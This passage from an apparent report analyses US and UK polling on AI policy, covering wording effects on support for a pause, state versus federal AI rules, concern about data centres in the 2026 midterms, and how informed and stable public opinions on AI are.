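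That introduction gave only the signatories' side. To test whether this mattered, YouGov showed each of 1,000 adult citizens one of three versions at random on 7–11 April. Support was 61% with the original introduction, 57% with no introduction, and 60% when the introduction also included critics' view that the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research. Opposition ranged from 19% to 22%. YouGov concluded that the wording seemed to have little effect.

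The experiment was too small to detect a modest effect, though. With about 333 people per version, and support near 60%, the margin of error on the difference between two versions is

1.96 × √( 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 / 333 ) = 0.074, or 7.4 points.

YouGov would have needed about 1,150 people per version to reduce the margin of error on the difference to 4 points. Still, a majority backed the pause without any introduction, so the one-sided wording cannot have produced most of the support.

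The 2023 AIMS survey asked about the same pause in two ways. One question repeated YouGov's wording. The other gave only the critics' side, telling respondents that critics of the letter had argued AI research could "create enormous social and economic benefits" (both questions appear in Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis, 2023, *Public Opinion on AI Safety*). Anthis and colleagues report that support for the pause was 69.1% with YouGov's wording and 65.9% with the critics' framing.

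The design may have reduced that three-point difference. Both percentages are shares of all respondents, so the same people evidently answered both questions, and some may have wanted to be consistent. Anthis and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary their framings systematically. The critics' argument was also rather weak, because it consisted of general praise for AI research and included no drawbacks of a six-month delay.

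Support was lowest in an April poll of 2,444 American adults by Rethink Priorities, a research group. Its question attributed the letter to "some" technology leaders rather than to more than 1,000, and added that other technology leaders disagreed. Fifty-one percent supported a pause, 25% opposed it, 20% were neutral and 4% did not know.

Rethink Priorities suggests that its more neutral framing may explain the lower support. Its "neutral" answer option probably explains only a little of the gap, since 24% took no side, compared with 20% in YouGov's two-sided version. Part of the gap could also come from the sample, which Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, an online platform for research participants.

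| Survey (2023) | What respondents read first | Support for a pause |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, 3 April | The signatories' fears | 69% |
| AIMS, May–July | The signatories' fears | 69% |
| AIMS, May–July | The critics' case for AI research | 66% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | The signatories' fears | 61% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | Both sides | 60% |
| YouGov, 7–11 April | No arguments | 57% |
| Rethink Priorities, April | Disagreement among technology leaders | 51% |

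Wording doesn't explain every difference between polls. YouGov asked an identically worded question in two polls about a week apart and got 69% in the first and 61% in the second. That gap is larger than any between the versions that YouGov or AIMS tested within a single survey. By the second poll, the letter was no longer fresh news and YouGov had changed the preceding questions.

In every YouGov and Rethink Priorities version of the question, supporters outnumbered opponents by at least two to one, so that finding was safe to cite in 2023. The claim that two-thirds of Americans wanted a pause was less reliable, and 51% is too close to half to confirm a majority.

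Extra information can also leave support unchanged while increasing opposition. The AI Policy Institute's August 2023 poll included a more detailed version of its question on slowing AI development. According to the Sentience Institute, 72% preferred slowing down in both versions, but 15% preferred speeding up in the detailed version, compared with 8% in the other.

### Statements that are easy to agree with

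Some people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster shows them, which is called acquiescence. AIMS is one of the few surveys that can be used to estimate it, because it included both "I support government regulation that slows down AI development" and the same statement with "oppose". Among people who gave an opinion, 71% agreed with the "support" version and 37% with the "oppose" version. These add up to 108%, so roughly 8% or more must have agreed with both.

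A common correction for acquiescence, the tendency to agree with statements regardless of their content, is to average the share who agree with a statement and the share who reject its opposite. Here that gives (71 + 63) / 2 = 67%. Acquiescence may therefore have added about four points to the 71%, too few to put the majority in doubt.

In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 82% to 86% of respondents agreed with each of three agree-disagree statements about keeping AI under control. Support was lower, at 59% to 78%, on eight questions about federal oversight that offered an alternative or asked whether people supported or opposed a policy. The institute calls these questions "framings" and says support persists across them. But they cover different policies, such as testing by government experts and mandatory review, so the 19-point range does not measure the effect of wording alone.

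Industry groups use agree-disagree statements too. TechNet, a trade association for American technology companies, wants national rules for AI instead of separate state laws. It hired Morning Consult to survey 1,978 registered voters on 22–24 November 2025. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) contains eleven such statements, all supporting TechNet's case, for example that a national standard would give start-ups a chance against bigger companies. Between 60% and 72% of respondents agreed with each. The poll included no opposing statements, so it can't show how many people would have agreed with those as well.

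One of the eleven combined the claim that state and local authorities may lack the knowledge to identify security vulnerabilities with the claim that they should not set "national security standards" for AI. Unsurprisingly, 68% agreed, since few people expect a city council to handle national security. TechNet dropped the word "national" in its press release, *Large Bipartisan Majority of Americans Want a Single National AI Development Policy*, and reported that 68% thought these authorities "should not set security standards", which made the result sound like a much broader objection to state laws.

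Other statements are so mild that agreement reveals very little. *Preliminary survey results* (Dreksler, McCaffary and colleagues, 2023) reported that Americans and Europeans overwhelmingly agreed that AI needs to be managed carefully, which both the head of an AI company and a supporter of a total ban could accept.

### Missing answers and missing costs

TechNet's main question had no "not sure" option. When asked which they preferred "even if neither is exactly right", 71% of respondents chose a single national policy on AI development and 29% chose 50 states with their own policies. On most of the survey's other policy questions, 11% to 22% answered "don't know". Many of them presumably had no firm view on this question either, but Morning Consult had to count them on one side or the other.

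Leaving out a middle option has a similar effect. The polling firm Public First surveyed more than 2,000 UK adults in 2024 for the Center for Data Innovation, a sister organisation of the partly industry-funded Information Technology and Innovation Foundation. *What does the public think about AI?* (Dupont, Baron and colleagues, 2024) reports that 40% wanted to slow the development of superintelligence, 35% wanted to keep roughly the present pace and 10% wanted to accelerate it. ControlAI's poll eight months earlier asked people whether they supported or opposed a slowdown in AI capabilities, and 57% supported it. The subjects were not quite the same, but some of that 57% would probably have chosen the present pace if it had been an option.

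Public First also let people say that a policy was unnecessary now but might be needed later. Only 17% wanted to ban new AI research now, and 40% called a ban a bad idea, but about half the public were open to one at some point. Supporters and opponents of a ban could therefore both cite these answers in their favour.

The survey listed possible policies without mentioning any drawbacks. Of those policies, 70% of respondents favoured making AI companies legally liable for harm and 68% favoured making them disclose details of their models and safety tests. But 56% also agreed that Britain should move cautiously before creating new laws, to avoid unintended consequences. So at least 26% wanted both immediate liability and caution about new laws.

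ITIF's *Brits More Optimistic Than Not About AI* overstates what the 56% shows when it presents the figure as a limit on public support for regulation. The statement mentioned a drawback of passing laws but none of waiting, just as the list of policies mentioned only what new rules would do. A person who wants Parliament to pass a well-drafted AI law next year could agree with every part of the statement.

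Sometimes an added detail changes what people are asked to accept, so a shift in support is more than a wording effect. Public First found Britons almost evenly divided on using AI to diagnose patients, with 38% in favour and 35% against. Support rose to 73% if a human doctor double-checked the result. Those are different services, so people had good reason to answer differently. They also have good reason to answer differently when the alternative to a temporary halt is mandatory standards rather than no rules at all.

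### Names and descriptions

In January 2023, Monmouth University polled Americans about AI, describing it as "computers that can think for themselves". Only 9% expected AI to do more good than harm. In Rethink Priorities' poll three months later, 48% did. Rethink Priorities gives Monmouth's description and its own wider choice of answers as possible reasons for the difference.

The samples may matter more, however. In Monmouth's poll, 55% of respondents favoured a federal agency to regulate AI as the Food and Drug Administration regulates medicines, compared with 70% in Rethink Priorities' poll, which used very similar wording. If the description had simply frightened people, Monmouth should also have found more support for regulation than Rethink Priorities did.

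TechNet's survey included something close to a proper experiment on wording. About half the respondents read a statement that "individual states" should not have power over how companies develop AI products elsewhere in the country. The other half read the same statement about "large states like California or Texas". 64% of the first group agreed, compared with 60% of the second. The margin of error on that difference is just over four points, so naming the states may have had no effect.

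Party names seem to matter more. Demand Progress, a progressive campaign group, surveyed 2,257 likely voters on 24–25 November 2025 about a proposal to stop states from regulating AI. In its *National AI Toplines* (2025), 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said states should be allowed to make their own AI laws. A later question described the proposal as a Republican one that Democrats opposed, and gave each party's argument about adding it to a military spending bill. Then 65% of Democrats but only 32% of Republicans sided with the states. The gap between the parties grew from 10 points to 33, and Republicans went from narrowly favouring state laws to favouring the proposal to block them. Some may have been reacting to the national security argument, but the party labels probably explain much of the change.

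Other words have such strong associations that few people will choose against them. In Common Sense Media's 2025 poll on state AI laws, 86% put protecting children online first, while 7% preferred to avoid regulation for the sake of growth. In the same poll, 59% opposed the proposed ban on state laws. That figure is a much better guide to opinion on the ban than the 86%.

Demand Progress also asked voters whether they worried more about too much or too little regulation, both of business in general and of AI. They were evenly divided on business, with 45% worrying more about too much and 44% about too little. On AI, 68% worried more about too little and 21% about too much. Among Republicans, 61% worried more about too much regulation of business, but 62% worried more about too little regulation of AI. A general liking for the word "regulation" therefore cannot fully explain the support for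 AI rules in these polls.

### Does an earlier question affect a later one?

YouGov's two polls from April 2023 offer some evidence on whether the order of questions affects the answers. In the large poll, people said how concerned they were that AI might end the human race just after reading about the open letter's "profound risks". In the follow-up, YouGov asked about extinction first, listed eight other possible causes and let people say that extinction by AI was impossible. The share at least somewhat concerned was 46% both times. YouGov changed several things at once, so opposing effects could have cancelled out, but there is no sign that the earlier mention of risk had inflated concern.

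TechNet's survey allows a more direct check, because respondents answered its main question twice. In between, they answered 12 other questions, most of them about how differing state laws could hurt start-ups, jobs or competition with China. The share choosing a single national policy rose from 71% to 75%, a modest increase after so many one-sided questions. TechNet put the 75% in its headline, but the 71% is the better measure of what voters thought before they read its arguments.

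### Safety, speed and China

Many AI polls ask people to choose between safety and speed, and the results depend heavily on the drawbacks given for each option. In the Axios Harris poll of May 2025, 77% preferred slow development, but the only drawback given for it was a delay to unspecified breakthroughs, while the fast option involved mistakes.

In a December 2025 Fox News poll of 1,001 registered voters, eight in ten favoured careful development to manage potential risks to the United States, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). The question included a serious argument for the fast option but still mentioned no downside to the careful one, so voters who wanted the United States to be both careful and ahead of China could choose careful development without giving anything up.

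The age pattern differed between these two polls. In the Axios Harris poll, baby boomers were the most likely to favour slow development (91%), compared with 74% of Generation Z and 63% of millennials. Fox found that voters under 30 were more likely to favour a careful approach than those aged 65 and over. One plausible reason is that the mention of China had more effect on older voters.

Public First's British poll asked respondents to choose between developing AI responsibly, even if that meant going more slowly and seeing countries such as China move ahead, and developing it rapidly so that Britain had the world's most powerful systems. The responsible option got 43% and the rapid one 39%, with 18% unsure. The word "responsibly" probably helped the first option, but only that option came with a drawback. In the King's College London survey from April 2026, which gave both options a drawback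 and left out China, 66% chose close regulation and 13% chose faster development. Opinion may have shifted in the two years between the polls, but their options differed too much for a comparison to measure any change.

Americans can still favour safety rules when a pollster mentions China. Change Research, a polling firm, surveyed 2,702 registered voters in April 2026. Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that a majority preferred stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead in AI to China, and that more Republicans favoured such rules than opposed them. A survey of 1,000 registered voters a month earlier by Napolitan News Service (2026) was less decisive. In that survey, 43% considered light regulation the greater risk, 33% saw more danger in strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead, and 23% were not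 sure.

A question can also lead with China. America's New Majority Project (2024), a conservative polling project, first told voters that slowing AI in the United States could make "China and the Chinese Communist Party" the world leader. It then asked whether that or rapid American development was the greater risk to Americans' safety. In both of the project's voter groups, more people chose China. The introduction gave a risk of slowing down but none of going fast.

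Even how important Americans consider leadership in AI depends on the question. Gallup found in 2025 that 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, and RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* describes a similar majority. But Pew Research Center found in June 2026 that only 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats considered it important to be the leader in AI. None of these figures measures how much safety people would give up to stay ahead.

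*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an experiment in which respondents in seven countries compared pairs of imaginary regulations. The experiment randomly varied whether each regulation aimed to protect people from AI harms or to strengthen innovation, whether governments or technology firms would write it, and whether it would be national or international. The features varied independently, with some restrictions, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices. Respondents preferred regulation aimed at safety over regulation aimed at innovation. This is better evidence than a question with a single loaded pair of options, but no proposal came with a drawback such as fewer jobs or a Chinese lead in AI.

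Voters divide more evenly when both options sound reasonable. In May 2026, Fox News asked whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on AI or act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination, six in ten Republicans chose acting alone, and independents split 50–50. In the same poll, 80% put protecting the public ahead of promoting innovation. The contrast suggests that some of the 80% gave that answer because it is hard to choose against protecting the public.

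### One proposal in seven versions

Results vary most on whether national rules should replace state AI laws. TechNet, Demand Progress and the Institute for Family Studies polled on this in November 2025, and the AI Policy Institute did so in June 2026.

| What respondents considered | Survey | Support for national rules only |
|---|---|---|
| A single national policy or 50 state policies, after 12 other questions | TechNet | 75% |
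| A single national policy or 50 state policies, first time asked | TechNet | 71% |
| Whether states should be allowed to make their own AI laws | Demand Progress | 35% |
| A single national standard or a national minimum that states can add to | Demand Progress | 34% |
| Whether states should still be able to add rules once Congress has set a standard | Demand Progress | 31% |
| Blocking state AI laws through a military spending bill | Institute for Family Studies | 19% |
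| Barring state rules, allowing them until Congress acts, or allowing them indefinitely | AI Policy Institute | 16% |

TechNet and Demand Progress polled within days of each other, so a change in opinion is unlikely to explain a gap of about 40 points. TechNet asked people to choose between a national policy and 50 separate ones, an alternative that sounds chaotic, and did not mention that states would lose any power. Demand Progress said that they would, and also offered a national minimum that states could add to, which 53% chose. TechNet's question had no suitable answer for people with that preference, and many evidently picked the national policy as the closer match. TechNet's respondents seem to have wanted some role for states, since 70% agreed that national standards could "still allow states to address concerns" about their own residents.

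Demand Progress' questions were also slanted. They followed questions about distrust of technology companies and, for many respondents, about the fight over the military bill. The option that let states add rules "if they want to" made those rules sound harmless and omitted the cost to companies of following many different laws.

Although the two polls had opposite aims, both found that most voters accept national rules for AI. In TechNet's survey 71% did, and in Demand Progress's 87% chose either a single national standard or a national minimum. Support was 35% or lower in every version that made clear that states would lose the power to regulate. So TechNet's 75% is not evidence that voters want to abolish state AI laws, and voters who oppose blocking those laws may still accept a national standard.

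It is harder to tell whether voters want states to keep their powers after Congress passes a law. Half of voters told the AI Policy Institute that states should regulate until Congress acts, and they may accept an end to state rules after that. But Demand Progress found majorities for letting states add to federal rules. The most popular answer in each survey gave both the states and Congress a role, so a pollster would need to offer both compromises in one question to find out which voters prefer.

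## How much do voters care about AI compared with other issues?

Americans are much less likely to name AI as a priority than prices, jobs or health care, though the share naming AI tripled between December 2025 and October 2026. Salience is pollsters' term for how important people consider an issue compared with others, especially when they vote. An issue can have broad support but low salience. For example, hardly anyone chooses a senator based on bridge safety, even though nearly everyone wants safe bridges.

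Depending on the question, the share of Americans who treat AI as important ranges from 1% to 56%.

### How pollsters measure salience

Gallup (2026) asks, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and sorts the open-ended answers into categories. The question doesn't mention AI, so only people who already have it on their minds will bring it up. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* has no separate category for AI, and the closest one, the advancement of computers and technology, stood at 1% in autumn 2026. That figure probably misses some concern about AI, because an answer about losing jobs to it could be counted under unemployment.

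A list reminds people of issues they might not have thought of, but the result depends on how many they can choose. In an NBC News poll in October, 3% said AI data centres were the most important issue facing the country, according to Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026). Navigator Research lets people choose five issues for the president and Congress to focus on, and 21% included AI that month. Someone who would rank AI fifth counts as much towards the 21% as someone who would rank it first. Allowing five choices also raises every issue's score. If everyone chose five from a list of 20, the average issue would get 25%.

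*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported that a September poll of 1,502 registered voters put AI last of 13 issues. The ranking doesn't show how far AI was behind the twelfth issue. The poll was for a new organisation founded by Alex Bores, a New York politician who campaigns for AI safety rules. The result is more believable because such a group would have wanted AI to rank higher.

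Some pollsters instead ask how much each issue affected a person's vote. These questions produce the highest figures because voters can call any number of issues important. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) compares several surveys from the November midterm elections, including NBC's exit poll, in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

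| What people were asked to do | Survey (2026) | Result for AI | Leading issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the most important problem in their own words | Gallup, autumn | 1% (all computers and technology) | – |
| Choose the most important issue | NBC News, October | 3% (AI data centres) | Cost of living |
| Choose five priorities | Navigator Research, October | 21% | Inflation, 61% |
| Rank 13 issues | Poll for Bores's organisation, September | Last | – |
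| Say how much each issue affected their vote | NBC exit poll, November | 56% (AI and data centres) | Government corruption, 90% |

An experiment by the polling firm TrueDot shows how much answers to this last kind of question depend on its wording. TrueDot surveyed 1,952 registered voters in late October and split them at random into two halves. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centres had influenced their vote, and 57% said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked how much only if they said yes. In that half, 33% reported any influence.

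The margin of error on a difference between two groups of that size is about 4 points, so chance can't explain a gap of 24. Lundry suggests that people asked how much something mattered tend to say it mattered at least a little. The 33% may be a little low, since regular survey-takers sometimes answer "no" to avoid a follow-up question. OpenAI paid for the survey and, because it needs data centres, has an interest in voters not minding them. That interest is a reason for caution about the survey's other results, but it can't easily explain a gap between two random halves of one sample.

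### How quickly has AI risen?

In Navigator's polls, the share of respondents who put AI among their top five issues rose from 7% in December 2025 to 11% in August 2026, 16% in September and 21% in October. No other issue that Navigator tested grew as much in 2026, and by October AI was level with crime and taxes. It was still well below health care (41%), the economy and jobs (44%) and inflation (61%).

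If each survey had about 1,000 respondents, a common size for national polls, the margin of error on the latest five-point rise would be 3.4 points before weighting. The ten-point rise since August is too large to be due to chance. Its cause is harder to identify because those two months included both the September argument over slowing AI and campaigns against data centres in several states. If the September news was the main cause, the share should fall again as people forget it.

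Many people who are uneasy about AI don't treat it as a priority. Half the voters in the poll for Bores's organisation said AI was moving too fast, yet the issue came last. In AP-NORC's September survey, 64% of adults said it was developing too fast. If that survey and Navigator's October survey measured the same public, at least 43% of Americans think AI is developing too fast but leave it out of their top five issues.

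### The 2026 midterm elections

Democrats won control of Congress on 3 November 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to AI. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) covered about 80,000 voters in all 50 states. About four in ten called the economy the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten said the state of democracy. That left roughly three in ten for all other issues, including health care, immigration and AI.

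Polls taken before the election had similar results. Gallup's *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that the economy, health care and the war in Iran were voters' top priorities. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey that asked 3,917 registered voters about several issues separately. In that survey, 84% said the economy was very important to their vote. The future of democracy followed at 73% and health care at 68%.

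CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most crucial issue. NBC found that 56% of voters considered AI and data centres a crucial or major factor, but only 23% called them "crucial". Government corruption was a crucial or major factor for 90%, the cost of living for 89%, the war in Iran for 74% and immigration enforcement for 73%. The two networks have shared exit-poll data in past elections, so their results may come from the same interviews. But the AP Voter Poll also found that about a quarter of voters considered AI data centres crucial.

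An issue can matter to voters without changing how they vote. CBS News (2026) says that opposition to data centres benefited Democrats, because most people who opposed one in their community voted Democratic. It also reports that opponents in Ohio favoured Democrat Sherrod Brown, who defeated Senator Jon Husted. But Democrats were more likely to oppose a local data centre to begin with, by 87% to 62% of Republicans in the CBS exit poll. If equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans had voted, all for their own party, 58% of opponents would have voted Democratic even if data centres had changed no votes.

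The results in individual races are also ambiguous. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres ended long Republican control of the governorships in Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). In Ohio's Senate race, Brown ran ads calling Husted "the face of data centers in Ohio" and won by about five points. But Reason, a libertarian magazine that favours data centres, notes that Democrats who featured them in ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, which left Democrats with little to attack. Democrats in difficult races may also have been more willing to campaign against data centres.

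Reason nevertheless calls this a data centre election, because almost nobody would have named data centres as their top issue in 2024. Lundry calls it an election about the cost of living, in which data centres were the part voters could see. Lundry's description fits the rankings better. Democrats' large margins also make it hard to credit the result to any single issue, as Reason acknowledges.

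### Opposition to local data centres

Polls consistently find that few Americans want a data centre nearby, but the share opposed varies. In 2026, Annenberg found 49% opposed, and *The Economist* and YouGov found 60%. University of Massachusetts researchers found 65% in an August survey of 1,000 adults, which they describe in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026). Jones' *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (2026) reports a Gallup survey in which seven in ten adults were opposed and 48% of all adults were strongly opposed. The NBC and CBS exit polls both put opposition at 76%.

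Some of the variation probably comes from people with no firm view. Political Wire's *Trump AI Data Center Push Faces Voter Backlash* (2026) reported an October CNBC poll in which 63% did not want an AI data centre nearby and 13% supported one. Among those who took a side, opposition was 83%. A pollster that left out the middle option would have found opposition between 63% and 83%. Opinion may also have hardened over the year. Long and Blaeser's *Democrats drive voter opposition to data centers, POLITICO Poll finds* (2026) reported a July poll in which attitudes had become more negative and more divided by party within six months.

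Opposition to data centres also depends on how close they would be. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split evenly on data centres nationally, 40% to 40%, but 52% opposed them in New Jersey and 65% opposed them in their own town. So at least a quarter opposed data centres locally but not nationally. These voters object to the location, and their answers are weak evidence of what they think about AI.

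People in 10 states also voted on 47 local measures about data centres on 3 November, and the side that wanted to restrict them won 46, by Lundry's count. Ballotpedia counted 40 wins out of 41 measures. About 260,000 people voted on the 47 measures, and 73% chose restriction. These results are more convincing than poll answers because all but ten of the measures were binding. In Wilmington, Ohio, about 80% voted to overturn the city council's decision to rezone some 546 acres for a data centre.

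The towns that held these votes, though, were not typical of the country. Ohio alone had 21 of the 47 measures, and some reached the ballot only because opponents had gathered signatures. Wording also mattered here. The vote for restriction averaged 76% in the 38 measures that used the words "data center" and 64% in the nine that did not. It averaged only 51% in five measures that changed planning procedures, such as adopting zoning rules.

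### Power bills, land, jobs and frontier risk

People object to data centres mostly because of costs and effects on their surroundings. In TrueDot's survey, the most common worry was higher electricity bills (23%), ahead of harms from AI (15%), strain on the power grid (15%) and water use (13%). The University of Houston found that 76% of Texas voters expected a new local data centre to raise their electricity bill. When the University of Massachusetts researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned environmental damage and 15% mentioned the effect on their quality of life.

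Americans have also grown more worried about AI's environmental effects and about losing their jobs to technology. In an AP-NORC survey, 53% were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41% a year earlier (Ramakrishnan and Sanders, *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, 2026). *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven points from the year before.

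Opposition to data centres is a poor measure of support for slowing AI, at least among supporters of Trump's MAGA movement. In the CNBC poll, nearly 55% of them wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27% preferred a pause. Yet 40% would oppose a data centre within 10 miles of their home, and 29% would support one.

Voters' concerns about AI go beyond their bills. Navigator asked people to choose their two greatest concerns about AI from a list that included higher energy costs. Safety and security came first at 44%, followed by the economy and society at 35% each. The safety option mentioned cyberattacks, scams, dangerous weapons and AI threatening humanity, so the 44% could include people worried about fraudulent phone calls as well as people worried about human extinction. Safety still came ahead of jobs and a possible economic crash in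 this question about AI itself, whereas electricity bills came first in a question about data centres.

These results suggest that people worry about AI for many reasons, but the AI concerns that affected the midterms were largely about local costs and land. The University of Massachusetts researchers argue that Democrats now have an electoral incentive to put AI regulation on their agenda. That may well be true, but limits on data centres or protection from higher electricity bills would address most of the complaints their respondents gave. A law requiring safety tests for frontier models would do nothing about data centres or electricity bills.

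Some voters also resented who makes the decisions. In TrueDot's survey, 28% said that politicians not listening had affected their vote, and 23% cited the data centres themselves. That complaint could apply to frontier AI too, though TrueDot asked about it in connection with data centres.

### Salience in Britain

In Britain, AI was not among the top issues in Ipsos's published Issues Index results from February to July 2026. For the index, which has run for decades, Ipsos asks people each month to say in their own words what the most important issues facing the country are. As with Gallup's question, people had to think of AI without a reminder, and an issue that a few per cent mention would not reach the top of the list.

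Britain's Office for National Statistics asks people to choose important issues from a list. The cost of living and the National Health Service have usually been the top choices. The list can measure concern about AI only if it includes AI. Otherwise, someone worried about losing work to AI has to choose employment or the economy.

The Ipsos results for February to July predate the warnings of September 2026, after which YouGov reported that British worry about AI had risen. People can worry more about AI without ranking it higher among the issues they care about, so this rise doesn't show that AI climbed the list. In the United States, Navigator's figure rose by ten points between August and October, but British voters had no national election or campaign against data centres in those months to draw their attention to AI.

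Labour promised an AI bill in 2024 but has yet to introduce it, even though large majorities in Britain support such legislation. Ministers would probably have found it harder to wait if voters considered AI nearly as important as the health service.

### Can politicians ignore the majority?

Politicians risk few votes by ignoring majority opinion on AI if voters choose candidates for other reasons. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in the midterms. Of these staff, 93% chose inflation and the cost of living and 6% chose AI or data centres, with almost no difference between Democrats and Republicans. Their judgement was reasonable at the time, since only 7% of Americans had put AI among their top five issues in Navigator's December survey.

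AI companies have a stronger incentive than voters to pay attention to AI policy. Leading the Future, a political fund backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. It soon made Bores its first target, and he lost his race for Congress in New York. When few voters choose a candidate for his position on AI, well-funded opposition can lose him more votes than that position wins, even with ads that don't mention AI.

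Bores's defeat is weak evidence about public opinion, however, because it was one race and voters had other candidates and issues to consider. It doesn't show that they rejected AI safety rules or that the spending decided the result. Other politicians may still see it as a warning, which would give the industry influence even if the money changed few votes.

Voters may also give AI low priority because the parties offer them little choice on it. Someone who wants safety tests for frontier models can vote on that basis only if one candidate supports them and the other doesn't. Democratic and Republican voters largely agree on such tests, and in AP-NORC's September survey neither party was clearly more trusted on AI.

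Data centres partly test this explanation, because candidates did campaign on them. Reason describes them as "a practical non-issue" in 2025, and a year later over half of voters called them a major factor. According to the campaign group Climate Power, an exit poll by Hart Research gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)). Climate Power has an interest in that result, but the result is consistent with voters having begun to associate the parties with different positions.

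It is unclear, though, whether candidates made voters care about data centres or noticed that they already did. Pew's October survey suggests that Republican politicians had good reason not to defend data centres. Among Republican voters, 44% disliked officials who supported building them in their area, and only 14% liked such officials. Among Democratic voters, 75% disliked them.

The two explanations can reinforce each other, since parties avoid subjects that voters rank low, and voters then hear less about them. The growth in concern about data centres shows that this can change within a year. But people could oppose a local data centre and blame it for their electricity bills. Rules for frontier models involve no local site or electricity bill, so a candidate who campaigned on them might not get the same response.

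## How informed and how stable are these opinions?

Voters rank AI low among their concerns, so many may have given it little thought before a pollster asked. Many people know little about what the leading companies are trying to build, and support for developing AI has fallen since 2025. But few people seem to answer at random, and most still want safety rules after reading arguments against them.

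### Two theories of survey answers

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse argued that much of the public has no real view even on prominent political issues. Many people make up answers on the spot, which researchers call non-attitudes. His evidence came from repeated interviews with the same Americans over four years. On a typical policy question, about 65% of people took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

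In Converse's simplest model, some people have fixed views and everyone else in effect tosses a coin. If *s* is the share with fixed views, the share who take the same side twice is

s + (1 − s) / 2

For this to equal 13/20, *s* must be 0.3, so only three people in ten would have a real opinion. The model closely fitted one abstract question, about government and private business in areas such as housing and electricity, but fitted the others less well.

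Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, agreed that answers are unstable but gave a different reason. They argued that most people hold conflicting ideas about most issues and answer a pollster from whichever come to mind first. Someone might believe both that AI will help doctors and that it will destroy jobs, and a news story or an earlier question can affect which belief they think of. In Zaller's fuller theory, which MIT OpenCourseWare lecture notes summarise, people also pick up political messages and tend to accept the ones that fit their existing views.

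Poll totals can stay the same while individuals change their answers. Zaller and Feldman cite a study in which researchers asked the same Americans about getting along with Russia in January and June 1980. About 41% favoured co-operation in January and 43% in June, yet only about half the respondents gave the same answer both times. Pollsters publish only the totals for most AI polls. The Annenberg centre interviewed mostly the same people in spring and summer 2026, but its totals don't show how many of them changed their answers.

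Applied to AI, Converse's theory predicts that many answers will be random and have little connection with a person's other opinions. Zaller's predicts that people will find arguments on both sides convincing, change their reasons with the news, and divide along party lines once party leaders do.

The question about the pace of AI allows a rough check on random answering, because people who picked at random would choose "too slowly" as often as "too quickly". Only 2% chose "too slowly" in Pew's February poll, so at most about 6% can have picked at random among the three answers. In AP-NORC's September poll, 8% chose it, so up to 24% could have picked at random. The other respondents weren't answering at random, but some may have had only a vague impression that AI was moving fast.

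People's answers on AI policy also fit with their other views. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed the 2023 AIMS survey and found that support for slowing or banning AI was higher among people who saw more risk in it and among people who trusted the government, and lower among people who trusted AI companies. Random answers would not produce these patterns. A habit of agreeing with everything would not easily explain them either, because people with that habit would tend to report both trust in AI companies and support for restrictions.

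### What people know about AI

Public First's 2024 survey is one of the few that asked about frontier developers' goals. Dupont and colleagues report that 40% of UK adults said they had not known that leading AI laboratories were trying to create superintelligence. The true share was probably higher, since some people don't like to admit they didn't know something. It may have fallen since then, because superintelligence has had much more publicity.

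Only 31% were confident that they could explain how modern AI models worked. Many thought of the models as ordinary computers, good at maths and bad at sounding sympathetic, which Dupont and colleagues call almost the opposite of the truth. Any test of public knowledge about AI goes out of date quickly. AI has become far better at maths since 2024, so this belief would now be partly right.

A newer and much larger survey found that 97% of people in Britain aged 16 and over were aware of AI. The government's science and technology department, DSIT (2026), surveyed 30,698 people between November 2025 and March 2026, using a random sample of addresses. The share who said they knew "a lot" or "a fair amount" about AI was 84% among those aged 16 to 19, 48% among those aged 55 to 64 and 9% among those aged 85 or over. People rated their own knowledge, and a teenager who uses a chatbot every day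 may know nothing about how its developer tests it.

In the University of Maryland survey, 69% of American respondents had read or heard "a lot" or "some" about recent developments in AI, and 31% had read or heard a little or nothing (Program for Public Consultation, *Americans on Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Slightly more, 35%, had heard little or nothing about concerns about AI.

Support for regulation does not seem to come mainly from ignorance. In the Maryland survey, 93% of people with a postgraduate degree wanted government tests for AI programs that make important decisions about people, compared with 75% of those who had not gone beyond high school. Independents had heard the least about AI and were also the least supportive, at 63%, compared with 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats.

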